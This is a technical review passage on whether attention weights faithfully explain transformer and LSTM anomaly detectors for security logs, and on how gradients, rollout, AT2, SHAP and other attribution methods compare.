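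The weights must sum to 1, so they rank the events in a window against each other and cannot report that none of them matters. Suppose that four events match the query terribly, with scores of −10, and a fifth matches it badly, with a score of −7. The softmax gives the fifth event

e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + 4e⁻¹⁰) = 0.83

The result would be the same if the scores were 10 and 13. An analyst would see one event highlighted strongly in both cases.

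The same constraint makes weights hard to compare between alerts. An event with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.45 in a window with nine other events whose scores are 0. With 99 such events, its weight falls to 0.07, even though the event and its match with the query are the same.

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a network can put spare weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Clark and colleagues, as cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, suggested that BERT uses the separator marker this way when a head finds nothing relevant, and the marker's short vectors support that reading. Weight on the marker then reduces the contribution of the other tokens. For example, if a delimiter in a log line has a weight of 0.60 and a value of 0, the real fields share the remaining 0.40. Deleting the delimiter and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 would make the fields' contribution two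 and a half times as large. The delimiter's weight therefore affects the output, but it doesn't mean the delimiter was suspicious.

### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues ask whether a head's output determines its weights. They call the weights *identifiable* if it does. Take n positions with weights aᵢ and values vᵢ, and add a number cᵢ to each weight. The new weights are valid and the output is unchanged if

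Σᵢ cᵢ vᵢ = 0

Σᵢ cᵢ = 0

aᵢ + cᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The first condition keeps the weighted average the same, the second keeps the sum of the weights at 1, and the third prevents negative weights. If each value has d components, the first two conditions give d + 1 linear equations in n unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists when n is greater than d + 1. Shrinking the changes enough then satisfies the third condition, because the softmax makes every original weight positive.

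A small case with four events and two-component values shows this at work (all figures invented).

| Event | Value | Original weight | Change | New weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logon | (1, 0) | 0.10 | +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| File copy | (0, 1) | 0.10 | +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Remote logon | (1, 1) | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Logoff | (0, 0) | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

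The changes in the weights sum to 0. Multiplied by the values, they also sum to 0, so both sets of weights give the output (0.55, 0.55). An analyst would look at the remote logon and the logoff under the original weights, but at the failed logon and the file copy under the new ones.

The last column shows what Brunner and colleagues call *effective attention*. They split the weights into a part that becomes zero when multiplied by the values and a part at right angles to it, and keep only the second. The original and the new weights have the same effective weights, which also give the output (0.55, 0.55). The logoff's effective weight is zero because its value is zero. Effective weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative, so they are harder to read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines an alternative, "efficient" attention, that remains a probability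 distribution.

BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so any input of 66 or more tokens is guaranteed to have alternative attention weights that produce the same output. A few log messages could reach that length. On passages of up to 128 tokens, Brunner and colleagues found that raw and effective attention differed more as length grew. The large weights on the separator marker in the middle layers disappeared from effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings from vector lengths.

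The guarantee does not cover every detector. In Brown and colleagues' Semantic 1 version, the values are hidden states with 128 components, but the U66 line has only 10 tokens when cut into fields and 57 when cut into characters. In windows this short, different weights can give *exactly* the same output only when some values are redundant. For instance, if two failed logons have identical values, weight can be moved from one to the other without changing the output. Weights that give *nearly* the same output are easy to find at any length when hidden states are similar.

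*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) confirms that the weights can be identifiable when the sequence is no longer than the value vector. It therefore proposes extending the value vectors to the length of the token vectors and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. This removes one kind of ambiguity but does not affect mixing or polarity.

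As with Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, there is no evidence that the detector's attention layer could have computed the alternative set. But the later layers receive only the output, so their computations can't have depended on which of the two sets produced it. The weights can be non-identifiable even when each event is influential, because coordinated changes to several weights can leave the output unchanged. In the example, deleting the remote logon and rescaling the original weights changes the output from (0.55, 0.55) to (0.18, 0.18).

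### What gradients and LIME include

Some of these causes meet in a pair of theorems. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau study a classifier with a single attention layer, several heads and a linear output. It is simple enough for them to write down exactly how its attention weights relate to other explanations. With one head, and uₜ for the projection of token t's value on the output, their formula for the gradient comes to

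gradient for token t = αₜ × [A + (uₜ − ū) B / √d]

Here ū is the weighted average of all the projections, d is the number of components in the query, and A and B are vectors that do not depend on t. The A term describes how changing the token changes its value, and the B term describes how changing the token changes its weight. An increase in weight raises the output if the token's projection is above ū and lowers it if the projection is below ū.

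Everything in the formula is multiplied by αₜ, which helps explain why attention and gradients often agree somewhat. In this classifier, a weight near zero means a gradient near zero, but the gradient can be large or small when the weight is large. Low weights would therefore be more informative than high ones. This relationship holds only for small changes, since replacing a routine event with a very different one could give that position a large weight. It also fails once a recurrent layer has mixed the tokens.

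The second theorem concerns LIME, a method that removes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. Each word's coefficient in that model serves as its explanation. For one head and a long text, the coefficient is approximately

1.5 × (αₜuₜ − α′ₜu′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and u′ₜ are the weight and projection of the placeholder that replaces a removed word. Suppose the placeholder contributes nothing. A logoff with a weight of 0.50 and a projection of 0 gets a coefficient of 0, and a failed logon with a weight of 0.10 and a projection of 4 gets 0.60. Attention ranks these two events the other way round.

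Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME can offer more useful insights than attention weights. This is convincing for their classifier, because both methods account for the values and the output layer, which attention weights don't reflect. But the theorems don't prove that either method is faithful in general. For example, LIME's coefficient also depends on the placeholder, so the explanation will be poor if the placeholder is badly chosen.

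The assumptions also matter for logs. The classifier has one layer and no nonlinear steps after attention, and the LIME theorem assumes that no token occurs twice. In experiments, the approximation worked on reviews with some repeated words, but it is expected to fail when many tokens are identical. HDFS logs contain only 29 event types, so repetition is normal. This version of LIME also removes all copies of a word together, so an analyst could not use it to determine which of several identical failed logons mattered.

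### Making hidden states differ

Other researchers have tried to change the network so that its weights become more meaningful. Mohankumar and colleagues addressed the similarity of hidden states in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state the part that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier states. Their Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM whose training penalises conicity:

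loss = prediction loss + λ × conicity

The penalty reduced conicity by between 70.6% and 93.2%. On full film reviews, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. On the diabetes records, conicity fell from 0.61 to 0.08 with accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy fell more on questions about CNN articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%.

The weights also became more informative. Shuffling them changed the output much more than before, and on several datasets, removing a smaller share of the top-ranked states was enough to change the classifier's decision. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. People who compared heatmaps from the two networks preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 72.3% of Yelp reviews, although this result concerns plausibility.

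Hidden states can differ from one another without each describing its own token. A network could satisfy a penalty on similarity by storing a different mixture of the whole window at each position, and an attention weight would still not belong to one event. The penalty is also a problem for logs. If the same heartbeat message appears ten times, its ten hidden states perhaps *should* be alike, but the penalty pushes the network to make them differ.

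### Tying a state to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder went after the mixing itself. They argue that a classifier has no reason to preserve each word in its hidden state, because its training rewards only the final answer. One remedy, which they call tying, penalises the squared distance between each hidden state hₜ and the vector eₜ of the word at that position:

penalty = (δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

T is the number of words and δ sets the strength. Another remedy is to hide some words and train the network both to restore them and to classify the text. Each cell in the table gives F1 with the learned weights and, in brackets, how many points F1 drops when equal weights replace the learned ones after training.

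| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Tying | Restoring hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 84.2 (2.8) | 83.5 (7.0) | 82.8 (5.9) |
| News articles | 95.9 (2.3) | 95.0 (3.3) | 95.2 (1.5) |
| Newsgroup posts | 90.9 (9.8) | 91.4 (39.7) | 91.5 (76.3) |
| Full film reviews | 88.3 (10.0) | 87.1 (56.2) | 87.5 (22.8) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (21.6) | 91.3 (31.4) | 89.7 (35.0) |

Both remedies usually made the classifier depend more on its weights, and they lowered F1 by less than three points. The hidden states also carried more information about their own words. On news articles, tying lowered the average single-position probability from 0.887 to 0.615, so neutral words no longer produced a confident answer by themselves. Appending each word's vector to its hidden state was less reliable, and on film-review sentences it made the classifier depend slightly less on its weights.

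Tutek and Šnajder count this dependence in favour of the weights because it leaves fewer alternative explanations for the same answer. That is reasonable, but as in the equal-weights tests by Vashishth and colleagues, a large loss shows only that the classifier needs its weights, not that the most heavily weighted word determined the answer in a particular case. Tutek and Šnajder also say that the method is not foolproof.

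Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary results with deeper networks suggest that attention weights may have less influence in larger detectors, even with tying. With three LSTM layers, using equal weights lowered the ordinary classifier's score on full film reviews by only 1.2 points. It lowered the tied classifier's score by 7.6 points, compared with 56.2 with one layer. The extra layers apparently let the network mix the words more before attention, and tying did less to prevent it. Tutek and Šnajder had not tuned these networks and advise caution.

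### Training attention on human highlights

A third approach is to train the network where to put its weights. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM to judge how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. Annotators had marked the words that revealed the relation, such as "hurt" in a sentence about socialised medicine hurting Medicare. The training penalised differences between the network's attention and a target that spread all the weight evenly over the marked words.

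The faithfulness test replaced each word in turn with a placeholder to find the word whose removal most reduced the classifier's confidence. It then measured that word's rank by attention weight and the total attention weight on all the words ranked above it. Random attention would give a total of about 0.5.

Training attention worked on GFBF, a collection of sentences in which one thing helps or harms another. For correct predictions, untrained attention ranked the most influential word 8.46th on average, and the words ranked above it had a combined weight of 0.78. Trained attention ranked it 2.02nd, with a combined weight of 0.10 above it, and training on 100 annotated examples gave nearly the same result. When the input was known to contain a relation and the classifier only had to predict its direction, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7% with trained attention.

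The other dataset, MPQA, covers opinions and attitudes. Training the attention also raised accuracy on the corresponding task, from 62.4% to 68.7%. People who compared heatmaps preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of cases and the untrained attention in 18.0%, with the rest ties. Yet the trained weights did not identify the word the classifier relied on most. On average, that word ranked 16.98th by weight, and the words ranked above it had a total weight of 0.688, which is worse than random.

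Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations are the cause. Marked passages averaged fewer than two words in GFBF but more than four in MPQA, where they included words the classifier may not have needed. They also mention that a model may have a pathway separate from attention. In their network, the last layer receives only the weighted average of the hidden states, so such a pathway would have to run through the recurrent layer. Training only the attention weights does not stop that layer from mixing information from different words.

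This failure is a serious warning for a SOC that wants to train attention on its analysts' highlights. When an analyst marks a whole burst of events during an attack, the highlight is closer to MPQA's long passages than to a single decisive word. Training on such highlights might make the display more convincing to analysts, but not necessarily more faithful.

None of these three groups tried its remedy on anomaly data. Mohankumar and colleagues, and Tutek and Šnajder, used text and clinical records, while Zhong and colleagues used only text about sentiment and related effects. FaithLog, the model in *Walk the Talk*, was trained on logs and is closer to what a SOC needs, but it was trained for almost the same deletion test that it later passed. The diversity and tying penalties would be practical to try, since neither requires labelled attacks. Training on highlights requires analysts to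 mark events in confirmed alerts, and even the 100 examples that sufficed on GFBF could be hard to collect where attacks are rare.

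## Are attention weights in transformers more faithful, and can combining them help?

In a transformer's first layer, each hidden state describes one token and its position, because no recurrent layer mixes the inputs before attention. Attention explained text classifiers best when each hidden state described a single token in this way. The advantage shrinks from the second layer on, because the first layer has already mixed the tokens. Researchers have tried to compensate by combining the weights of many layers and heads. These combinations have remained unreliable when they use attention weights alone, but have done much better when they include gradients or the measured effects of removing inputs.

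### What a single weight covers

An attention layer in a transformer does not replace the hidden state at a position. It adds its output to the state that was already there, through what engineers call a *residual connection*:

new state = old state + attention output

A small network then processes each position separately and adds its output in the same way. An attention weight therefore describes a share of the update, not of the new state. Suppose a position gives a failed logon a weight of 0.90. If the old state has length 10 and the attention output has length 1, the new state is mostly what the position held before. If the lengths are reversed, the failed logon dominates, but the heatmap is the same.

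Layers also multiply the routes that information can take. In a 12-layer transformer that reads 20 events in both directions, information from one event can reach the final state of another along 20¹¹ routes, or about 200 trillion, even counting all the heads in a layer as one. A single attention weight describes one step on some of these routes.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) tested how well attention weights reflect word importance in a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads. The model predicted with 96% accuracy whether the next verb should be singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". Like BERT, it had a classification token, an extra token whose final state alone determines the prediction. Abnar and Zuidema averaged that token's attention weights over the heads in each layer and compared them with the effect of replacing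 each word with a placeholder. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four, and 0.29 in the last. Although the last layer is closest to the decision, its weights were a much poorer guide to which words mattered than those of the first.

### Weight on the first token

Language models that read only from left to right often put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Xiao and colleagues named this the *attention sink*. Dangal and Shakya (2026) came across it in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* while measuring how attention falls with distance in Wikipedia text. The average weight fell steeply over the first 40 or 50 tokens and then levelled off. At a distance of exactly 100, where their sampling could land on the first token of the text,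 it jumped to about 9 times its value at distance 95 in GPT-2, 13 times in OPT-1.3B and 29 times in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They excluded that distance from their analysis.

Heads probably put heavy weight on the first token for the same reason they put it on separators in BERT, which is that spare weight has to go somewhere harmless. The first token is convenient in a left-to-right model because it is the only one that every position can read.

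This could badly mislead an analyst if the detector reads a sliding window of events. The first position holds the oldest event in the window, which changes each time the window moves, so a sink would highlight one arbitrary event after another. Hiding the first token's weight and rescaling the rest exaggerates the remaining weights. If the first token has 0.95, a failed logon 0.03 and everything else 0.02, rescaling raises the failed logon to 0.60, which makes a nearly inactive head appear to focus strongly on that event.

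### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input tokens. *Attention rollout* treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the proportions along each route and adds up the routes, which amounts to multiplying one matrix per layer. To account for the residual connection, it first averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, in which every position gives all its weight to itself:

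A = 0.5 × (attention weights, averaged over heads) + 0.5 × identity

Take two tokens and two layers. Each row holds the weights that one token gives to the first and second token.

| | Attention weights | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first token | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 1, second token | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Layer 2, first token | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 2, second token | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) |

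In layer 2, the second token takes 0.1 of its information from the first position and 0.9 from its own. But its own position already contained some of the first token after layer 1:

0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.37, 0.63)

The last layer alone gives (0.2, 0.8), so it understates the first token by nearly half.

The result depends on the 0.5 in the formula, which is an assumption. Without the residual term, rollout gives (0.68, 0.32), so the first token appears to matter more. If the residual connection carries 80% of the information instead of half, the result is (0.16, 0.84). Rollout does not measure the real proportion, which can differ between layers and positions.

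*Attention flow* uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. An input's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final state. In the example, the first token can send 0.1 through the first position and 0.3 through the second, for a total of 0.4. The second token can send only 0.7, because the pipe in layer 1 is narrower than the one in layer 2. The scores, (0.4, 0.7), need not sum to 1 because each is calculated separately. Abnar and Zuidema calculate that doubling the number of tokens makes rollout take 4 times as much computation and flow 16 times as much, which is a serious drawback for long windows of events.

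On the verb task, the correlation with the effect of replacing words was 0.29 for the last layer's weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. However, the plain weights of the first layer reached 0.69. The methods hardly helped on DistilBERT, a 6-layer model trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. Over 100 sentences, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

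*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared rollout with integrated gradients on the same kind of model and task. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a baseline input and the real one. Rollout often emphasised the classification token, punctuation and common function words, while integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because Kancharla reports no scores and judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction, which measures plausibility instead.

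In left-to-right models, rollout also favors early tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema warn. Suppose the second of two tokens gives both tokens an equal weight of 0.5 in all 12 layers. Rollout averages these weights with the identity matrix, so the second token keeps 0.75 of its own information per layer and about 0.03 (0.75¹²) after all 12. Rollout assigns the remaining 0.97 to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying either method.

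### Multiplying by gradients

Rollout also produces the same scores whichever output a developer wants to explain. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout does not distinguish inputs that supported a decision from inputs that opposed it, so contributions that should cancel can add up to a high score.

A gradient supplies the missing information. As in Serrano and Smith's experiments, a developer can multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which gives the weight's approximate contribution, sign included. Here is how it works for an anomaly score with two heads (invented figures):

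| Token | Head 1: weight, gradient | Head 2: weight, gradient | Mean weight | Mean of weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logon | 0.60, +2.0 | 0.10, +1.0 | 0.35 | +0.65 |
| Comma | 0.10, +0.1 | 0.80, +0.1 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Earlier successful logon | 0.30, −1.5 | 0.10, −1.0 | 0.20 | −0.28 |

The mean weights put the comma first. The products put the failed logon first and show that the successful logon lowered the score.

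Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with *relevance propagation*, which starts at the output, gives the chosen class a relevance of 1, and works back through the network. At each step, it divides the relevance of a number among the inputs that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a number has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 0.75 and 0.25.

Proportional division causes problems when contributions have opposite signs. If the two sides of a residual connection contribute 100 and −99, the result is 1, and proportional division gives them relevances of 100 and −99. These still sum to 1, but such numbers grow until they are useless after a few layers. Chefer and colleagues therefore count only positive contributions inside the learned layers, and rescale the two sides wherever the network adds or multiplies two sets of hidden values. Here,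 rescaling gives about 0.503 and 0.497. This keeps the numbers small, but the side that almost cancelled the other now appears to have supported the result nearly as much.

They then multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads and combine the layers much as rollout does:

layer map = identity + mean over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

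The final explanation is the classification token's row in the product of all the layer maps. Since the relevance and the gradient both depend on the class, a developer can produce one map for "attack" and another for "normal". The "normal" map would show the events that counted against the alert. Neither map contains negative scores, so an analyst would need both to see the evidence for and against the alert.

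### How the combinations rank on polarity

Liu and colleagues included these methods in their polarity test, which checks whether the top-scoring input pushed the model's confidence in the direction its score implied. The transformers they tested were VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. The table ranks the methods from best to worst by the share of cases that failed the test, and also gives their comprehensiveness (higher is better).

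| Method | What it uses | Share failing | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic attention attribution | Weights × gradients, all layers | 0.212 | 0.318 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | Relevance × gradients, all layers | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Attention × gradient | Last layer | 0.287 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients of the inputs, from a baseline | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Attention × value length | Last layer | 0.423 | 0.146 |
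| Rollout | Weights, all layers | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Raw attention | Last layer | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Partial relevance propagation | Relevance, last layer | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Random scores | | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Input × gradient | Gradients of the inputs | 0.501 | 0.090 |

Raw attention was barely better than random scores at identifying an input that supported the answer, but its comprehensiveness was well above random, so it did find inputs that mattered. Rollout did slightly better than raw attention on polarity but clearly worse on comprehensiveness, so combining layers was no improvement by itself. The three best methods on polarity all multiply by gradients of the attention weights. These gradients seem to account for most of the improvement, since the best method, which Chefer's group proposed later, omits relevance propagation, and relevance without gradients did about as badly as raw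 attention.

Liu and colleagues also tested the gradient's sign and size separately. On Yelp reviews, raw attention failed in 31% of cases. Multiplying it by the sign alone reduced this to 16%, by the size alone to 15%, and by the whole gradient to 2%. The sign corrects the direction of a score and the size changes which input ranks highest, so discarding either loses much of the benefit.

Those Yelp classifiers used attention on top of recurrent or convolutional layers. In such networks, attention multiplied by gradients failed far less often (7% on average) than in the transformers. The tasks differed too, but depth probably explains part of the gap. When Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to classifiers for two review datasets, failures rose for almost every method. A gradient describes the effect of only a tiny change in an input, and with more layers it becomes a poorer guide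 to the effect of removing that input.

### Attention inside Shapley values

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) tested similar combinations on BERT text classifiers in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero and averaged over all layers and heads. They then divided the result among tokens using Shapley values, a method for sharing a total among the members of a group.

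In their most successful version, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of the scores that the classification token gives them. Each token then adds the same amount to every set, so its Shapley value is just its original score, apart from scaling, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge. The method therefore reduces to gradient-weighted attention. Their comparison is still useful because it shows which components help. The table gives comprehensiveness on film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb) and news articles (AG News).

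| Scores | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention between all pairs of tokens | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × gradient, all tokens (Grad-SAM) | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention × gradient, from the classification token | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

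Using the classification token's row of attention weights mattered about as much as adding gradients. Plain attention from that token roughly matched Grad-SAM, which uses gradients but sums scores from every position. Combining that row with gradients gave scores competitive with those from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by repeatedly masking inputs and rerunning the model. SHAP was better on sufficiency for full reviews (0.179 against 0.208, where lower is better) and for news (0.160 against 0.170).

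The gradient-weighted version needs only one forward and one backward pass, which makes it attractive for explaining large numbers of alerts. It also did well on a test that masks tokens, even though, unlike SHAP, it doesn't compute its scores by masking them.

### Learning which heads to use

Averaging treats every head alike, although heads differ a great deal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. During the answer, one head in layer 19 put its weight on the distances of his three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 weighted apparently unrelated words.

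Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head and scores a piece of the input, which they call a source, as follows:

score of a source = Σ over heads of θ × (attention from the generated text to that source)

To learn the coefficients, they removed random halves of the input tokens and recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. This took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a new answer requires no removals.

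Training a coefficient for each head could help the log classifier in *AnomalyExplainerBot*, where averaging the heads can give a low rank to a block address that only one head weights strongly. If that head's weights predicted the effect of deletions and the other heads' weights did not, training would give it a large coefficient and the address would move to the top of the ranking. Nobody has reported trying this on that detector.

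Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using four summarisation and question-answering datasets. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, attributing its final answers to the reasoning it wrote first. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources. For a second measure, the *linear datamodeling score*, they removed random sets of sources and computed the rank correlation between the answer's actual probabilities and those predicted from the sources' scores.

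AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on both measures. It did about as well as a method that fits a separate linear model to many removals for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as those from the task itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, computing the scores took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth the time of a backward pass, even when the program had to recompute the attention weights.

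Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that attention can faithfully predict the effects of removals if the method learns which heads to use. Because AT2 was both trained and tested on removals, their conclusion covers only one kind of faithfulness. A similar concern applies to FaithLog, but its developers had changed the detector to pass the test. AT2 leaves the model unchanged and predicts its behaviour on new examples, which makes its result more convincing.

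### Following influence through generated text

Some language models write intermediate steps before giving an answer, so an input can affect the answer through those steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, track this effect with an idea close to rollout. They score the influence of all earlier tokens on each generated token, set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and trace the influence back to the prompt.

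Suppose a language model writes one sentence of reasoning about two log events and then gives its verdict. Event A contributes 0.1 of the direct influence on the verdict, event B contributes 0.3, and the reasoning contributes 0.6. The influence on the reasoning is 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. B ranks first if we count only direct influence, but A ranks first if we include influence through the reasoning, with 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 to B's 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

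On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this step improved scores on every deletion test in Walker and Ewetz's main results, for all five underlying methods. Attention itself added little when they compared integrated gradients alone with integrated gradients multiplied by attention, summed over all heads and layers. On a multi-step question-answering task, with influence traced through the text, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.412 without attention and 0.418 with it for Llama 3 8B, and 0.361 and 0.369 for Qwen 3 8B. This does not contradict the results with gradients or learned coefficients, since both of those treat heads differently from one another, unlike a plain sum.

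### Moving the attention on purpose

If attention to a group of tokens matters, increasing it should change what a model does. Dangal and Shakya tried this with articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected help models carry context forward. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every layer and head, before the softmax. With the largest constant, 2.0, average attention to these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

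They found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse beyond that, so the net effect was near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, by up to 5.03 points, but they ran it with only two random seeds. They concluded that average attention describes a model's processing without controlling it, and that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain.

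The experiment's results call for some caution. The shift in attention was confirmed only at a distance of five, while many of the null results concern much longer distances. The methods section does not specify which measure of behaviour the percentage points refer to. Pushing every head equally might also fail even if attention in a few heads mattered a lot, as AT2's results suggest.

Dangal and Shakya's second argument is weaker. They placed four invented facts in a text and checked whether the model ranked the right name above three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They consider this result the opposite of what attention would predict, but LLaMA's attention fell more steeply with distance, so one would expect it to do worse. The better evidence is that both models improved as the distance grew and average attention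 fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

Another of their experiments tested the effect of commas, which received so much weight in Brown and colleagues' detector. Inserting commas between content words lowered the probability GPT-2 assigned to a later word by 0.007 at a distance of 80, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. This fits the guess that a model stores a summary in the hidden state at a comma. But the random words were also inserted at random positions, so the comparison does not isolate the comma's effect.

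### What this means for a detector

For a transformer that classifies a whole window of events, gradient-weighted attention is a reasonable first choice. The developer should take the weights from the position used for classification, include all layers, and keep negative products of attention and gradient instead of setting them to zero. Raw weights, averages over heads and attention rollout are poor substitutes, particularly when the analyst needs to know whether an event raised or lowered the score.

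AT2 suits a system that must explain far more alerts than it has the compute to rerun. However, a forecasting detector computes its attention weights before the next token arrives, and AT2's coefficients are fixed, so AT2 explains a single token the same way whether the destination computer is ordinary or alarming. Gradient-weighted attention avoids this, because the surprisal of C1966 has a different gradient from the surprisal of any other computer. The sign of an AT2 score also matters. A high score marks an input that made the text *more* probable, so an analyst investigating a high surprisal needs the inputs with negative scores, which should be the ones that made the event less probable.

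None of these experiments used logs, alerts or sensor readings, so a developer would have to test the chosen combination on their own detector. The linear datamodeling score is well suited to that test. For a sample of alerts, the developer removes random sets of context events, records the anomaly scores and checks how well the attributions predicted them. Repeating the test with plain average attention would show whether the gradients or learned coefficients are worth the extra work.

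## Which other attribution methods can check attention on security and anomaly data?

An attention display shows which events received weight, but not whether those events affected the anomaly score. A developer can check this by comparing the weights with scores from attribution methods, which trace or measure each input's effect on the output. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation have the best record on security classifiers. Attribution is harder on anomaly detectors because most methods compare the real input with a reference input, and a badly chosen reference can look more anomalous than the attack.

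### How the methods score an input

Suppose that a window of log events contains two failed logons and that either one is enough to trigger an alert. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two logons, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

f = 8 × min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

The anomaly score f is 8 if the window contains one failed logon or both, and 0 if it contains neither.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the rate at which the score changes with it:

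rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a token, rᵢ is the dot product of the input and gradient vectors. In the example both logons get 0, because a slightly smaller x₁ leaves the score at 8. The method misses any input whose effect has levelled off.

*Integrated gradients* avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

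If the baseline has no failed logons, the gradient for each logon is 8 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so each logon gets 4. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the developer can check the arithmetic. In practice, a program approximates the integral in steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Chefer and colleagues combined with gradients, divides the output backwards through the network in proportion to each number's contribution. The total stays the same in every layer:

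Σᵢ rᵢ (first layer) = … = Σᵢ rᵢ (last layer) = f(x)

The two logons contributed equally, so each gets 4. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small constant to the denominators to keep relevances from becoming enormous when contributions nearly cancel.

*Occlusion* replaces one input at a time and measures the change:

rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with input i replaced)

Leave-one-out is the special case in which the tester deletes the input. Both logons get 0 again.

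*LIME* fits its linear model g to the detector's outputs on randomly altered copies x̃ of the input. It gives each copy a weight π(x̃) according to its similarity to the original, and minimises

Σ π(x̃) × (f(x̃) − g(x̃))²

The average score is 8 for the combinations that include the first logon and 4 for those that do not. When the four combinations are weighted equally, the first logon's coefficient is the difference between these averages, 4.

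*SHAP* estimates each input's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. If whichever of two failed logons is added first raises the score by 8 and the other adds nothing, each averages 4. An exact calculation for 20 events would cover 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. SHAP instead samples combinations and fits a linear model as LIME does, weighting the samples so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

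Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a method for security models whose inputs depend on their neighbours, as instructions in a program do. LEMNA replaces LIME's single linear model with a weighted mixture of K linear models, which can follow a curved decision boundary more closely:

f(x) ≈ Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ)

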